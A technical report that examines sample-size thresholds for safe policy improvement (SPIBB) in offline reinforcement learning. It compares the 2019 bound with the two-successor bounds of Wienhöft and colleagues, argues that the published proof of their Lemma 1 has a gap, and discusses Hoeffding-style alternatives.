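Suppose an action leads to any of 1,000 states with equal probability and the data contain ten tries. At least 990 states then have an estimated probability of zero, although their true probabilities add up to at least 0.99, so the L1 error is at least 2 × 0.99 = 1.98. Similarly, with k equally likely states and n tries, the error is at least 2·(1 − n/k). Getting it below 1 takes more than k/2 tries, even if every try leads to a different state.

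When there are many records per successor, the expected error follows from a short calculation. Each successor has probability 1/k, and its estimate has a standard deviation of √((1/k)·(1−1/k)/n). The average absolute error of a roughly normal estimate is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. Adding this up over k successors gives

expected L1 error ≈ √( 2·(k−1) / (π·n) )

or about √(2k/(πn)) when k is large. The individual errors shrink as k grows, but more slowly than their number increases. Keeping the total constant requires a number of records proportional to k − 1.

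The next table shows how many records are needed to reduce the expected error to 0.00125, the value in the earlier example. The last column repeats the SPIBB formula for a process with k states.

| Equally likely successors k | Records for an expected L1 error of 0.00125 | N∧ with k states |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 million | 32 million |
| 100 | 40 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 | 407 million | 902 million |

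For large k, the formula's count is only about 2.2 times what the expected error requires. At 25 states the ratio is higher, because a larger share of the count is needed to make the bound hold for all pairs simultaneously with 90% confidence.

Replacing the observed frequencies with a better estimator would not remove the growth. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives the minimax risk, the expected error of the best possible estimator on the distribution hardest for it. For a fixed k and many records, this risk is √(2(k−1)/(πn)) plus a smaller term, and the observed frequencies have about the same worst-case error. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ₁ Loss* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2014) proves tight bounds for the harder case in which the number of outcomes grows with the number of records.

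They also consider distributions whose entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is at most H. The worst expected error of the observed frequencies then approaches 2H/ln n, where n is the number of records, and does not depend on the number of outcomes. But halving this bound requires squaring the number of records, so it does not help lower the threshold.

For a given k, the expected error is largest when the probabilities are equal. A single move on the grid has only four outcomes, one much more likely than the others, and about 640,000 records reduce its expected L1 error to 0.00125. The formula gives 32 million partly because it allows for all 25 squares where a run of bootstrapped actions can end.

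The growth comes from bounding the L1 error, but a guarantee can bound other quantities instead. A small L1 error ensures that the model's average over successors is accurate for every possible assignment of values to them. If only one assignment matters and it was chosen without using the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a single average, and the bound on that average doesn't depend on the number of successors. Scholl and colleagues use this in a soft variant of SPIBB that bounds the error in the baseline's own values. The logarithm in their bound is log(2·|S|·|A|/δ), which for Wet Chicken at δ = 0.05 is 8.5 instead of 25.8.

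With a million recorded steps, the worst 1% of this variant's runs averaged 32.1, above the baseline's 29.5, but the guaranteed score was only 21.5. The proof also assumes that the recorded returns for each pair are independent, and returns from overlapping stretches of one long run are not. The new policy has to stay close to the baseline and choose actions that look at least as good by the baseline's estimated values, so getting the smaller logarithm means choosing from fewer policies.

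## How does splitting each step into two-way choices shrink the bound?

The term 2^|S| makes the required threshold grow in proportion to the number of states, because it allows a step to end in any state. If every step had at most two possible outcomes, 2² = 4 could replace it. Every Markov decision process has an equivalent two-successor model, in which chains of two-way steps replace the steps with more outcomes. Wienhöft and colleagues use this equivalence to derive two new bounds on the loss. For the hypothetical process with 100 states, the original theorem requires 100 million records per free pair, and the new bounds require about 21 million and 16 million.

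### Replacing one step by a chain

Suppose an action a in a state s leads to one of four states, s₁ to s₄, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A single draw can settle the outcome, but so can a series of yes-or-no draws: is it s₁, and if not, is it s₂, and if not, is it s₃? The construction adds an auxiliary state for each question after the opening one:

1. From s, action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to the auxiliary state x₂ with probability 0.6.
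2. From x₂, the process moves to s₂ with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and otherwise to x₃.
3. From x₃, it moves to s₃ with probability 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and otherwise to s₄.

An action with k successors needs k − 2 auxiliary states. If p_i is the probability of successor s_i, the process moves from x_i to s_i with probability

p_i / (1 − p₁ − … − p_(i−1))

This is the probability of s_i given that none of the earlier successors came up. The last auxiliary state decides between the two successors that remain. (The paper misprints the formula for the final branch, so the two probabilities there don't add up to 1. The correct value is p_k/(p_(k−1) + p_k).) Actions with one or two successors stay as they are.

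The auxiliary states must not change a policy's return, so the agent has only one dummy action there, τ, which gives no reward, and the discount factor is 1. With ordinary discounting at γ = 0.95, the value of s₄ would be multiplied by 0.857 instead of 0.95, because the chain puts s₄ three steps away instead of one.

The questions can come in any order and don't have to form a chain. One could first ask whether the outcome is one of s₁ and s₂, which has probability 0.7, and then ask which of the two it is. This also takes two auxiliary states, and Wienhöft and colleagues point out that only the number of these states matters for the bound. They mention that Richard Mayr and Eric Munday use a binary-tree variant in work on processes with infinitely many states.

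### Splitting the records in the same way

The learner doesn't know the true probabilities, so the proof also needs a two-successor version of the estimated model. Suppose the data contain 100 tries of a in s, of which 40 led to s₁, 30 to s₂, 20 to s₃ and 10 to s₄. The records then divide as follows:

| Where the split occurs | Records | One outcome | The other outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, after action a | 100 | s₁: 40 | x₂: 60 |
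| x₂ | 60 | s₂: 30 | x₃: 30 |
| x₃ | 30 | s₃: 20 | s₄: 10 |

Multiplying the estimated probabilities along each path restores the original frequencies:

- s₁: 40/100 = 0.4
- s₂: 60/100 × 30/60 = 0.3
- s₃: 60/100 × 30/60 × 20/30 = 0.2
- s₄: 60/100 × 30/60 × 10/30 = 0.1

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the successor's own count divided by 100. The general proof uses the same cancellation with k successors.

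A recorded step that ended in s₃ becomes three records, one for each split on its way: from s to x₂, from x₂ to x₃, and from x₃ to s₃. The 100 original records become 100 + 60 + 30 = 190. Wienhöft and colleagues stress that the extra records add no information. The splitting also requires no knowledge beyond the data. The estimated chain leaves out any successor that never occurred in the records, just as the ordinary estimated model gives it probability zero.

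### What the construction preserves

By Theorem 1 of the paper, every transition of the original process corresponds to exactly one path in the two-successor model, with the same probability. Every policy therefore has the same performance in both, provided that it takes the dummy action in the auxiliary states. By Theorem 2, both results also hold between the ordinary estimated model and the one built from the split records.

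The proof of the new guarantee uses these equalities to move into the two-successor model and back out of it:

1. The new policy and the baseline each perform equally well in the true process and in its two-successor version.
2. In the two-successor version, the argument of Laroche and colleagues limits how far the new policy can fall below the baseline, and no step there has more than two successors.
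3. The resulting limit contains the measured improvement, which is the same in the estimated two-successor model as in the ordinary estimated model.

The final statement therefore refers only to the original process and data, so nobody has to build the two-successor model to use it. SPIBB runs as before and returns the same policy for a given threshold. Only the loss ζ that the theorem assigns to that threshold changes. A user can keep the threshold and get a stronger guarantee, or lower the threshold and keep the same guarantee.

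For the middle step, Wienhöft and colleagues rebuild the options of the 2019 proof inside the two-successor model. They apply Weissman's inequality with two successors at every free pair, then use the value-error lemma for both the new policy and the baseline. They treat every dummy action as bootstrapped, whatever its count, because a policy makes no choice there. In the example, the split at x₃ has only 30 of the 100 records, and it is doubtful whether the published proof correctly handles the errors at such splits.

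### Where the new logarithm comes from

With N∧ as the threshold, the theorem claims that the new policy falls below the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

ζ = [4·V_max / (1−γ)] · √( (2/N∧) · log( 8·|S|²·|A|² / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π′, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

Setting the measured improvement to zero and solving for the threshold gives

N∧ = [32·V_max² / (ζ²·(1−γ)²)] · log( 8·|S|²·|A|² / δ )

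Everything outside the logarithm is the same as in the 2019 theorem. Inside it, two substitutions turn 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| into 8·|S|²·|A|².

The exponent |S| becomes 2, so 2^|S| becomes 4 and the product becomes 8·|S|·|A|. Nothing else would change if the original process already had at most two successors per step.

The inequality must hold in the larger model, so the state count must include the auxiliary states. Each of the |S|·|A| original state-action pairs has at most |S| successors and needs at most |S| − 2 auxiliary states. The total is at most |S| + |S|·|A|·(|S| − 2), which Wienhöft and colleagues round up to |S|²·|A|. For a process with 25 states and four actions, the exact limit is 2,325 states and the rounded one is 2,500. Replacing |S| with |S|²·|A| gives 8·|S|²·|A|².

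The next table shows each contribution separately for 25 states and four actions at ζ = δ = 0.1, V_max = 1 and γ = 0.95. The logarithm is multiplied by 1.28 million, so each unit of the logarithm adds that many records to the number required per free pair.

| Factor in the logarithm | Origin | Its logarithm | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | room for errors in the mean rewards, kept from 2019 | 0.69 | 0.9 million |
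| 4 | sign choices for two successors, 2² | 1.39 | 1.8 million |
| \|S\|²·\|A\| = 2,500 | states, including auxiliary ones | 7.82 | 10.0 million |
| \|A\| = 4 | actions per state | 1.39 | 1.8 million |
| 1/δ = 10 | failure probability | 2.30 | 2.9 million |
| Product | | 13.59 | 17.4 million |

Several of these factors are larger than the argument requires. Wienhöft and colleagues treat the rewards as known, so they don't need the first factor of 2. Weissman's inequality multiplies the exponential by 2^k − 2, which for two successors is 2 rather than 4. The factor |A| in the fourth row counts four actions in every auxiliary state, although each of these states has only the dummy action. Without the excess, the logarithm is log(2·|S|²·|A|/δ), or 10.8, and the bound is about 13.8 million records.

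The construction replaces 2^|S| with 4·|S|·|A|. This factor's contribution to the logarithm falls from 17.3 to 6.0 at 25 states, and from 693 to 9.7 at 1,000 states. The requirement still grows with the number of states, but slowly. Each doubling adds 1.8 million records per free pair, whatever the starting size, whereas going from 100 to 200 states under the original formula adds about 90 million.

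With two-way steps, most of the 17.4 million required records are now needed to rule out rare large errors at thousands of pairs simultaneously. A two-way step with equal probabilities reaches an expected L1 error of 0.00125 after about 407,000 records, and the requirement is 43 times that number.

### Why two successors and not four or ten

Splitting each step into choices with more than two outcomes would need fewer auxiliary states, but a larger exponent. If every choice has at most k outcomes, a tree for one original pair has at most about |S|/(k − 1) auxiliary states. Wienhöft and colleagues derive the logarithm for this general case in their appendix:

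log( 2·|S|²·|A|²·2^k / ((k−1)·δ) )

Only 2^k/(k−1) depends on k:

| Outcomes per choice, k | 2^k/(k−1) | Extra records per free pair, compared with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 0.4 million |
| 5 | 8 | 0.9 million |
| 10 | 113.8 | 4.3 million |

Two and three outcomes give the same minimum. If 2^k − 2 replaced 2^k, two would be the only best value, because the ratio would be 2 for two outcomes and 3 for three. Wienhöft and colleagues have another reason for choosing two. A choice with two outcomes has a single unknown probability, so they can calculate the error more precisely than with Weissman's inequality.

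### When the new threshold is lower

The two formulas differ only in the logarithm, so comparing them means comparing 2·|S|·|A|·2^|S| with 8·|S|²·|A|². The new threshold is at most as high as the old one if

2^|S| ≥ 4·|S|·|A|

With four actions, the right-hand side is 16·|S|. The condition holds from seven states up, since 128 exceeds 112 at seven states, while 64 is less than 96 at six. Having more actions raises this minimum number of states only a little. With 1,000 actions, the new formula is better from 16 states up.

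In processes below the boundary, a user can keep the original threshold, because the policy doesn't depend on which proof justifies the number. The second new bound may be lower than both the original and the first new bound. For six states and four actions in the same example, the original formula gives 13.2 million records, the first new bound 13.7 million, and the second about 9.0 million.

### A closer look at one unknown probability

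For the second bound, Wienhöft and colleagues treat each record at a two-way split as a trial that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success, p, is unknown. They start from a uniform prior, which assigns equal plausibility to every value of p between 0 and 1, and update it with the records. After k₁ successes and k₂ failures, the plausibility of p is proportional to

p^k₁ · (1−p)^k₂

This is a beta distribution with parameters k₁ + 1 and k₂ + 1. In the example with 40 records of s₁ and 60 of the other successors, its mean is 41/102, or about 0.40, and 95% of its probability lies between roughly 0.31 and 0.50.

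The guarantee needs such an interval for every split, each with a much smaller chance, δ_T, of missing the true value. Wienhöft and colleagues set δ_T to δ/(|S|²·|A|²), so that the chances over all pairs of the two-successor model add up to at most δ. For the 25-state example, δ_T is 0.1/10,000, or one in 100,000.

The width of the interval depends on how the records divide, which the user doesn't know when setting the threshold. The appendix argues that an even division gives the widest interval, so the bound uses that case throughout. With 100 records, the 95% interval is about 0.19 wide if they divide 50 to 50 and about 0.12 if they divide 90 to 10.

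Let b be the point below which a beta distribution with both parameters equal to n/2 + 1 has probability δ_T/2. By symmetry the interval runs from b to 1 − b, so its width is

ε = 1 − 2b

This width also limits the L1 error. The estimate lies in the middle of the interval, so it is off by at most half the width, and an error in one of two probabilities implies an equal and opposite error in the other. Replacing Weissman's bound by this ε gives

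ζ = [4·V_max / (1−γ)] · (1 − 2b) − [ ρ(π′, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

where b is calculated with n = N∧. The paper's Theorem 4 prints 1 − b instead of 1 − 2b, but its overview table has the factor 2, and so does the lemma on which the theorem rests. The printed theorem can't be what the researchers meant. As b never exceeds 1/2, the error term would always be at least 2·V_max/(1−γ), which is 40 in the example, however many records there were. Engelen and colleagues also include the factor 2 when they restate the formula, which they call the "currently best-known" bound on ζ.

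### Finding the threshold by binary search

This bound can't be solved for N∧ in closed form, because b depends on N∧ through the inverse of the incomplete beta function. But ζ falls steadily as N∧ rises, so a binary search can find the smallest sufficient threshold.

For 25 states, the search can start with the range from 0 to 17.4 million, the Weissman-based bound, which is always at least as high as the threshold being sought. The midpoint, 8.7 million, gives an error term of 0.120, which is above the allowed 0.1. The next midpoint, about 13.1 million, gives 0.098, which is low enough. The one after that, 10.9 million, gives 0.107, which is too high. About 25 such steps narrow the range to a single whole number near 12.5 million.

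For counts of this size, the beta distribution is so close to a normal distribution that a short formula gives practically the same answer. With an even division, its standard deviation is about 1/(2·√N∧). The interval has to extend z standard deviations to each side, where z is the distance that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability δ_T. Its width is then z/√N∧, and solving for the threshold gives

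N∧ ≈ [16·V_max² / (ζ²·(1−γ)²)] · z²

In the example, the factor before z² is 640,000. With δ_T at one in 100,000, z is 4.417, which again gives 12.5 million.

The beta bound needs 4.9 million fewer records than the other bound, which needs 17.4 million. About 1.8 million of that reduction comes from avoiding the factor of 8 inside the Weissman-based logarithm, since a two-sided error for one unknown probability needs only a factor of 2. The other 3.1 million comes from calculating the probability of a large error almost exactly, whereas Hoeffding's inequality, which underlies Weissman's, gives only an upper limit on that probability.

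### Two meanings of the failure probability

Replacing Weissman's inequality with the beta distribution also changes what δ means. Weissman's inequality is frequentist, so the process is fixed and δ limits the share of data sets for which the guarantee fails.

The beta interval is Bayesian. It treats the data as fixed and assigns probabilities to the processes that could have produced them, as does the criterion from which Laroche and colleagues started. The interval's stated probability is not guaranteed for each possible process separately, and it depends on the prior being reasonable.

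A uniform prior over all probability distributions on four successors does not give a uniform prior for every split in the chain, so a uniform prior is not an obvious choice for the splits. The expected probability of s₁ is 1/4, and the prior for the opening split is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3. The parameters are 1 and 2 at x₂, and only at x₃ are they 1 and 1, which makes the prior uniform. Wienhöft and colleagues extend the interval formula to other beta priors. In that formula, the prior's parameters act like additional records, so a larger sum of parameters makes the interval narrower. The uniform prior has the smallest sum of the priors in the chain, so it gives the widest interval, and the bound uses it for all splits.

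The choice of prior hardly affects a threshold in the millions. A uniform prior counts as two additional records. Wienhöft and colleagues also give the limiting case of a prior with no weight, where the same width requires exactly two more real records.

The lower threshold also doesn't depend on the Bayesian reading. For a fixed process whose true probability at a split is 1/2, the observed frequency also has a standard deviation of 1/(2·√N∧) across data sets, so the normal approximation gives about 12.5 million records for a frequentist guarantee of the same kind. The two readings can differ more when the threshold is small, because the prior then has more influence and the normal approximation is poor.

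### How many records the bounds require

The table compares all three thresholds for the hypothetical process that Wienhöft and colleagues use, with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and ζ = δ = 0.1. The values were recalculated from the formulas, using the normal approximation for the beta bound.

| States | SPIBB, 2019 | Two-successor, Weissman | Two-successor, beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12.5 million |
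| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 900 million | 27 million | 22 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues write that the original threshold and the Weissman-based one differ by a factor of 10 at around 100 states. Their formulas give a factor of about 4.8 at 100 states and reach 10 only near 250. Even the beta bound is lower than the original by a factor of only 6.3 at 100 states. At 1,000 states, the factors are about 34 for the Weissman-based threshold and 42 for the beta bound.

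The new bounds depend on ζ and γ in the same way as before. For example, with γ = 0.99 and V_max still at 1, the two new thresholds at 100 states become about 520 million and 400 million.

On Wet Chicken, with δ = 0.05 and the loss of 8 that Scholl and colleagues accepted, the threshold falls from 2.07 million records per free pair to 1.18 million with the Weissman-based bound and about 0.87 million with the beta bound, though the guarantee is still as weak as before.

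On the 25-square grid, with no measured improvement, the guarantee starts to exclude bad policies at about 2 million records per free pair. Splitting each step into two-way choices lowers that count to 1.1 million under the Weissman-based bound and 0.8 million under the beta bound.

Wienhöft and colleagues themselves call the reduced counts "infeasible in practice". At 100 states, freeing all 400 pairs would require at least 6.4 billion recorded steps even under the beta bound.

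In their experiments, they therefore choose a small threshold for the original method and calculate which thresholds give the same loss under the new bounds. On the grid, a threshold of 100 corresponds to 55 under the Weissman-based bound and 27 under the beta bound, all with an error term of about 56.

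## Does the proof of the two-successor bound hold?

The published proof does not establish the two-successor bound. Theorems 3 (using Weissman's inequality) and 4 (using the beta distribution) both rest on Lemma 1 of the 2023 paper, and the proof of that lemma bounds the estimation error at the first split of each chain but not at later ones. The bound may still be true, and it follows from the 2019 argument when an action can lead to only a few states. But the published proof doesn't support the reduced thresholds when an action can lead to many states.

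### The definitions in the appendix

Lemma 1 is about a process in which no step has more than two successors. It gives the loss formula with log(8·|S|·|A|/δ), and Theorem 3 then applies it to the process enlarged by the auxiliary states. Like the 2019 proof, it folds bootstrapped steps into options, which run until the next free choice. In the appendix, Wienhöft and colleagues define these objects as follows, where τ is the dummy action and the superscript 2s marks the two-successor model:

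- The set of bootstrapped pairs is U = {(s,a) | #(s,a) < N∧} ∪ {(s,τ) | s ∈ S}, with # counting the split records.
- The option ω_a may start in I_a = {s | (s,a) ∉ U}.
- Its policy is "choose a, then follow π_b".
- It stops in state s with probability β(s), the total probability that the baseline gives to the free actions there.
- Its transition probabilities are P̈(s,ω_a) = P²ˢ(s,a).

The first line has a misprint, since τ exists only in auxiliary states, not in S. The next sentence, "actions in auxiliary states are always bootstrapped", makes the intended meaning clear, and the proof of Theorem 4 has the correct set.

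The last two definitions contradict each other. The only action in an auxiliary state is τ, which is bootstrapped, so the free actions there have a total probability of zero and the option never stops. Yet the last line assigns the option single-step probabilities, as if it always stopped right after a.

The earlier action has four successors, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The stopping rule implies that the option ends in s₁, s₂, s₃ or s₄, but the last line implies that it ends in s₁ with probability 0.4 or in the auxiliary state x₂ with probability 0.6.

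The proof then applies Weissman's inequality with two outcomes to every free pair. This bounds the error in the split between 0.4 and 0.6, but not the error in how the 0.6 is shared among s₂, s₃ and s₄. With 100 equally likely successors, it bounds the error in the estimated probability of only one of them, and not the error in how the remaining 99% is divided among the others. Which successor it covers depends on an arbitrary ordering.

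### Why the later splits matter

A small change to the construction shows that this reasoning can't be right. Suppose we add one more auxiliary state, x₁, in front of each chain, so that a leads from s to x₁ with certainty and x₁ then splits into s₁ and x₂. Every step still has at most two successors, and every policy performs as before.

Each free pair now has a single successor, so one record is enough to estimate that successor's probability correctly as 1, and the L1 error at every free pair is zero. By the reasoning of Lemma 1, the estimated model would then give the exact value of every permitted policy, and SPIBB could never do worse than the baseline, even with a threshold of 1.

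A simple case contradicts this. Suppose a safe action always leads to a state worth 0.5, while a risky action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a state worth 0. The baseline takes each action half the time, so its value is 0.3 without discounting. The data contain one record of each action, and the risky action's record shows the state worth 1.

In the estimated model, the risky action is worth 1 and the baseline is worth 0.75. The new policy always takes the risky action, so its estimated improvement is 0.25. With an error term of zero, that improvement would count as guaranteed. But the new policy's true value is 0.1, which is 0.2 less than the baseline's true value.

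Laroche and colleagues avoid this mistake in their 2019 proof by applying Weissman's inequality to the whole distribution over an option's end states, which includes any uncertainty about the bootstrapped steps.

Repairing Lemma 1 requires making the definitions agree on whether options stop in auxiliary states or continue through them. Neither choice leads to the published bound.

### If options stop in auxiliary states

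In this case, a is indeed followed immediately by one of two outcomes, s₁ or x₂. But an option for τ must then start in x₂, and the proof has no such option. If we add it, the estimates in auxiliary states must be accurate too, because the 2019 value-error lemma requires the same accuracy wherever an option starts.

The late splits have too few records to reach the threshold. With 100 equally likely successors and 1,000 records of the action, the last split in the chain has about 20 records. For 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, Theorem 3's formula allows an L1 error of 0.18 with 1,000 records and 1.28 with 20. For the last split to reach the threshold, the original pair would need 50 times as many records. At a loss of 0.1, it would need over a billion records per free pair, or ten times the 2019 threshold.

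Discounting causes a second problem. The value-error lemma contains the factor 1/(1−γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95. This factor depends on every decision being discounted, but steps out of auxiliary states are not. If every action has 100 equally likely successors, each action taken leads through about 50 splits on average, and the discounted number of splits is about 960 instead of 20. Arranging the auxiliary states as a balanced tree reduces this number to about 130. Wienhöft and colleagues point out that the discount is not constant and that the 2019 theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, but their adapted proof keeps the factor 1/(1−γ).

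These figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because the process rarely reaches the late splits. A split that it reaches with probability q has q times as many records as the original pair, so its error bound is 1/√q times as large. But the error matters only q times as often, so its contribution is √q times that of the first split.

Summing √q over all 99 splits gives about 67 for the chain and 22 for the balanced tree. By comparison, the 2019 formula, which treats the step as a whole and allows for all 100 successors, permits an error only 2.2 times as large as Theorem 3 does. Summing worst-case errors over the splits therefore gives a weaker bound than not splitting.

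### If options run through auxiliary states

This choice follows the paper's stopping rule and avoids the discounting problem, because every option includes at least one discounted step. But ω_a then ends in the original successors with their original probabilities, or continues from them if the baseline takes a bootstrapped action there. Including the chain in an option removes the states that the construction inserted and leaves the process with options from the 2019 proof, so the exponent in Weissman's inequality is again at least k, the number of successors, instead of 2.

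A sharper inequality than Weissman's can't bring the exponent back down to 2, because the error limit that the proof needs is false when the number of successors, k, is large. For example, when an action has 100 equally likely successors and n = 1,000 records, and the threshold is also 1,000, the formula √(2·(k−1)/(π·n)) gives an expected L1 error of 0.25.

The proof multiplies the probabilities by γ = 0.95 before comparing them, which reduces the expected error to 0.24. The table compares this expected error with the errors that the three theorems allow for 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1.

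| Quantity | L1 error with 1,000 records |
|---|---|
| Expected error, discounted | 0.24 |
| Allowed in Theorem 3 (two successors, Weissman) | 0.18 |
| Allowed in Theorem 4 (two successors, beta) | 0.16 |
| Allowed in the 2019 theorem | 0.40 |

By a normal approximation, the error stays below 0.18 in only about one data set in a thousand. The proof needs it to stay below that limit at every free pair in at least 90% of data sets.

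More records don't help, because the expected error and the allowed error both shrink with the square root of the count. At Theorem 3's threshold of 21 million, the expected error is about 0.0016, while the proof allows 0.00125. So no argument that relies on the L1 error of the original transitions can prove Theorem 3 in general, at least with the constants in the 2019 lemma.

### The same gap without auxiliary states

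Lemma 1 has this problem even in a process that never had more than two successors per step, because options also run through bootstrapped actions in ordinary states.

Suppose a leads from s to x, and the agent reaches x in no other way. In x, the baseline takes each of 100 actions with probability 0.01. Each action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the 200 states are all different. The baseline also often reaches these states by other routes, so all the choices in them are free.

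With 1,000 records of a and a threshold of 1,000, the pair (s, a) is free. Each action in x has only about ten records and is bootstrapped. Estimating an even split from ten records gives an expected L1 error of about 0.25. The option's error is the average of 100 such errors, so it is also about 0.25, or 0.22 after two steps of discounting. For 202 states and 100 actions at δ = 0.1, Lemma 1 allows an error of only 0.17.

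### Cases in which the bound still follows

If no option can end in more than k states, the 2019 argument works with 2^k in place of 2^|S|. Its threshold is at most as high as Theorem 3's whenever

2^k ≤ 4·|S|·|A|

With four actions, this allows up to 10 end states in a process with 100 states and up to 8 in a process with 25. On the 25-square grid, a move has at most four outcomes, so Theorem 3 holds there if every pair is free. But the user doesn't need Theorem 3 in such cases, because the formula with 2⁴ gives a lower requirement, about 13 million records per pair on the grid for ζ = δ = 0.1, compared with Theorem 3's 17 million. Once some pairs are bootstrapped, an option on the grid may be able to end in up to 25 squares, and this argument no longer covers it.

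The theorem may also hold because the 2019 lemma is looser than necessary. If the lemma's factor of 2 is unnecessary, as Laroche and colleagues suspect, the constant in the 2019 threshold falls to 8. With four actions and δ = 0.1, that threshold is then no higher than Theorem 3's for up to 79 states, and no higher than the beta threshold for up to about 50. Both 2023 theorems would then hold on the grid whichever pairs are bootstrapped, provided the smaller gaps in the 2019 proof can be filled. The factor is unnecessary when every pair is free and the rewards are known, because the earlier proof by Petrik and colleagues covers that case.

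With 100 states, neither of these arguments covers an option with more than 10 end states. The numerical check contradicts the error limit only when there are about 58 or more equally likely successors, so it doesn't show whether the limit holds between 10 and 58.

Even with 100 successors, the check doesn't show that SPIBB loses more than Theorem 3 allows, because the inequality it refutes is about probabilities and the theorem is about returns. For an L1 error to cause the largest possible value error, the model would have to overestimate the probabilities of the most valuable successors and underestimate those of the least valuable ones. With many successors, random errors largely cancel out when the model averages their values, so a proof that bounds the value error directly might succeed.

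### What stands, and what later publications add

Much of the 2023 paper is unaffected, including the equivalence between a process and its two-successor model and the beta interval for a single probability. The experiments run the ordinary SPIBB algorithm with lower thresholds, so their measured results don't depend on the proof either.

The new policy may take action a more often than the baseline, and then it also passes through the splits behind a more often. An estimation error at those splits then affects the two policies to different degrees and doesn't cancel when the proof compares them. Wienhöft and colleagues' treatment of the dummy actions is still understandable, because SPIBB tolerates poor estimates at bootstrapped pairs, where the new policy behaves as the baseline does, and all policies behave the same in an auxiliary state, where there is no choice of action.

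The proof of Theorem 4 makes the same assumption explicitly. It counts at most |S|·|A| free pairs and bounds the error only at these. The theorem divides the failure probability among |S|²·|A|² pairs, which is more than its proof requires. If only the opening splits mattered, dividing by |S|·|A| would be enough, and the beta threshold at 100 states would fall from 16 million to about 8.6 million.

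The conference version by Wienhöft and colleagues states the same Lemma 1 and Theorem 3 and refers to the extended version for the proofs. In 2025, Engelen and colleagues restated both bounds as established results in their background section and relied on SPIBB's correctness proof for their own method. One of them, Marnix Suilen, was also a joint first author of the 2023 paper.

Two doctoral theses followed in autumn 2025, Suilen's *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* and Patrick Wienhöft's *Statistical Model Checking with Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Either would be a natural place for a revised proof. The abstract of Wienhöft's thesis stresses that estimation methods must be sound, meaning that the true model lies within the confidence region with the stated probability. The abstract doesn't mention safe policy improvement.

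The objection to Lemma 1 is this report's own inference from the definitions in the appendix, not a published criticism, and readers can check it against those definitions. The paper by Wienhöft and colleagues has had little outside scrutiny so far, with six citations listed in Scopus, a citation database, in March 2026. The 2019 threshold of 100 million records per free pair therefore remains the better supported one for a process with 100 states whose options can lead to any state, at ζ = δ = 0.1.

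## How low could the threshold go in principle?

All the thresholds so far come from bounding the L1 error. A policy's performance depends on much less, only the expected value of the next state, and bounds on that expectation contain no 2^|S|. For a simpler learning problem than SPIBB's, researchers have proved that the number of records needed per pair is 1/((1−γ)ζ²), ignoring constants and logarithms. With γ = 0.95 and ζ = 0.1 this is 2,000, while the SPIBB formula has 1.28 million in front of its logarithm. Much of the difference comes from the constants omitted from the 2,000, and nobody has yet derived a threshold for SPIBB from this result.

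### Bounding one average

Let V assign a value to every state. At a pair (s,a), the estimated model misjudges the expected next value by

Σ_s′ ( P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a) ) · V(s′)

Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, write the difference between a policy's values in the two processes as a discounted sum of errors of this kind along a run, with V set to the policy's own values. The difference is therefore at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest error.

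If V is fixed before anyone collects the data, the model's estimate is the mean of N independent numbers between −V_max and V_max. Dividing the failure probability among all pairs, Hoeffding's inequality keeps every error below

V_max · √( (2/N) · log( 2·|S|·|A| / δ ) )

With 100 states, four actions and δ = 0.1, the logarithm is 9.0, compared with 78.3 in the SPIBB formula.

This is because errors in individual probabilities largely cancel. In the earlier case of 100 equally likely successors and 1,000 records, the expected L1 error is 0.25. If half the successors are worth 1 and the others 0, the average error in the expected next value is only about 0.013.

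### Why the learned policy breaks the argument

Now suppose someone assigns the values after looking at the records, giving 1 to each successor that appeared more than ten times and 0 to the rest. The model then overestimates the expected next value by half the L1 error, or about 0.125, which is ten times as much. A learned policy's values are less contrived, but they come from the same records, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply because it requires the values to be independent of those records.

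One remedy is to make the bound hold for every policy the learner might choose. Each policy has fixed true values, so the inequality applies to each one separately, and the probability that it fails for any of them is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. But with four actions and 100 states there are 4^100 deterministic policies, which add 138.6 to the logarithm, twice the 69.3 that 2^100 contributes to the SPIBB formula. Agarwal and colleagues note that a naive argument of this type makes the total number of samples grow with the square of the number of states.

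### Judging actions by the baseline's values

The baseline's true values don't depend on the records. Nadjahi and colleagues used this in Soft-SPIBB, the variant that gives each state an error budget ε for changes to the policy. They defined one error function for transition probabilities, which contains 2^|S|, and another for the baseline's action values:

e_Q(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · log( 2·|S|·|A| / δ ) )

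By their Theorem 1, a policy loses at most ε·V_max/(1−γ) if it stays within the budget as measured by e_Q and is "advantageous". A policy is advantageous if, in every state, the actions it chooses have at least as high an average value as the baseline's, according to the estimates of the baseline's action values.

To see why, consider the performance difference between the two policies. It equals a discounted sum over the states that the new policy visits, where each state contributes

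Σ_a ( π′(a|s) − π_b(a|s) ) · Q(s,a)

and Q holds the baseline's true action values. With estimated values, this contribution is at least zero because the policy is advantageous. Estimation errors can lower it by at most ε·V_max, and the discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ).

In the example with 100 states, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a budget of ε = 0.005. Suppose the new policy moves probability from one action to another in the same state and both have the same number of records. The theorem then requires these counts:

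| Probability moved | Records for each of the two actions |
|---|---|
| 1 (a complete switch) | 2.9 million |
| 0.10 | 29,000 |
| 0.01 | 290 |

So a guarantee of this kind can allow small changes after a few hundred records. But after the first step, ordinary policy iteration evaluates the new policy and improves on it, and the result may no longer be advantageous. Nadjahi and colleagues point out that their algorithms meet the theorem's conditions if stopped after one iteration.

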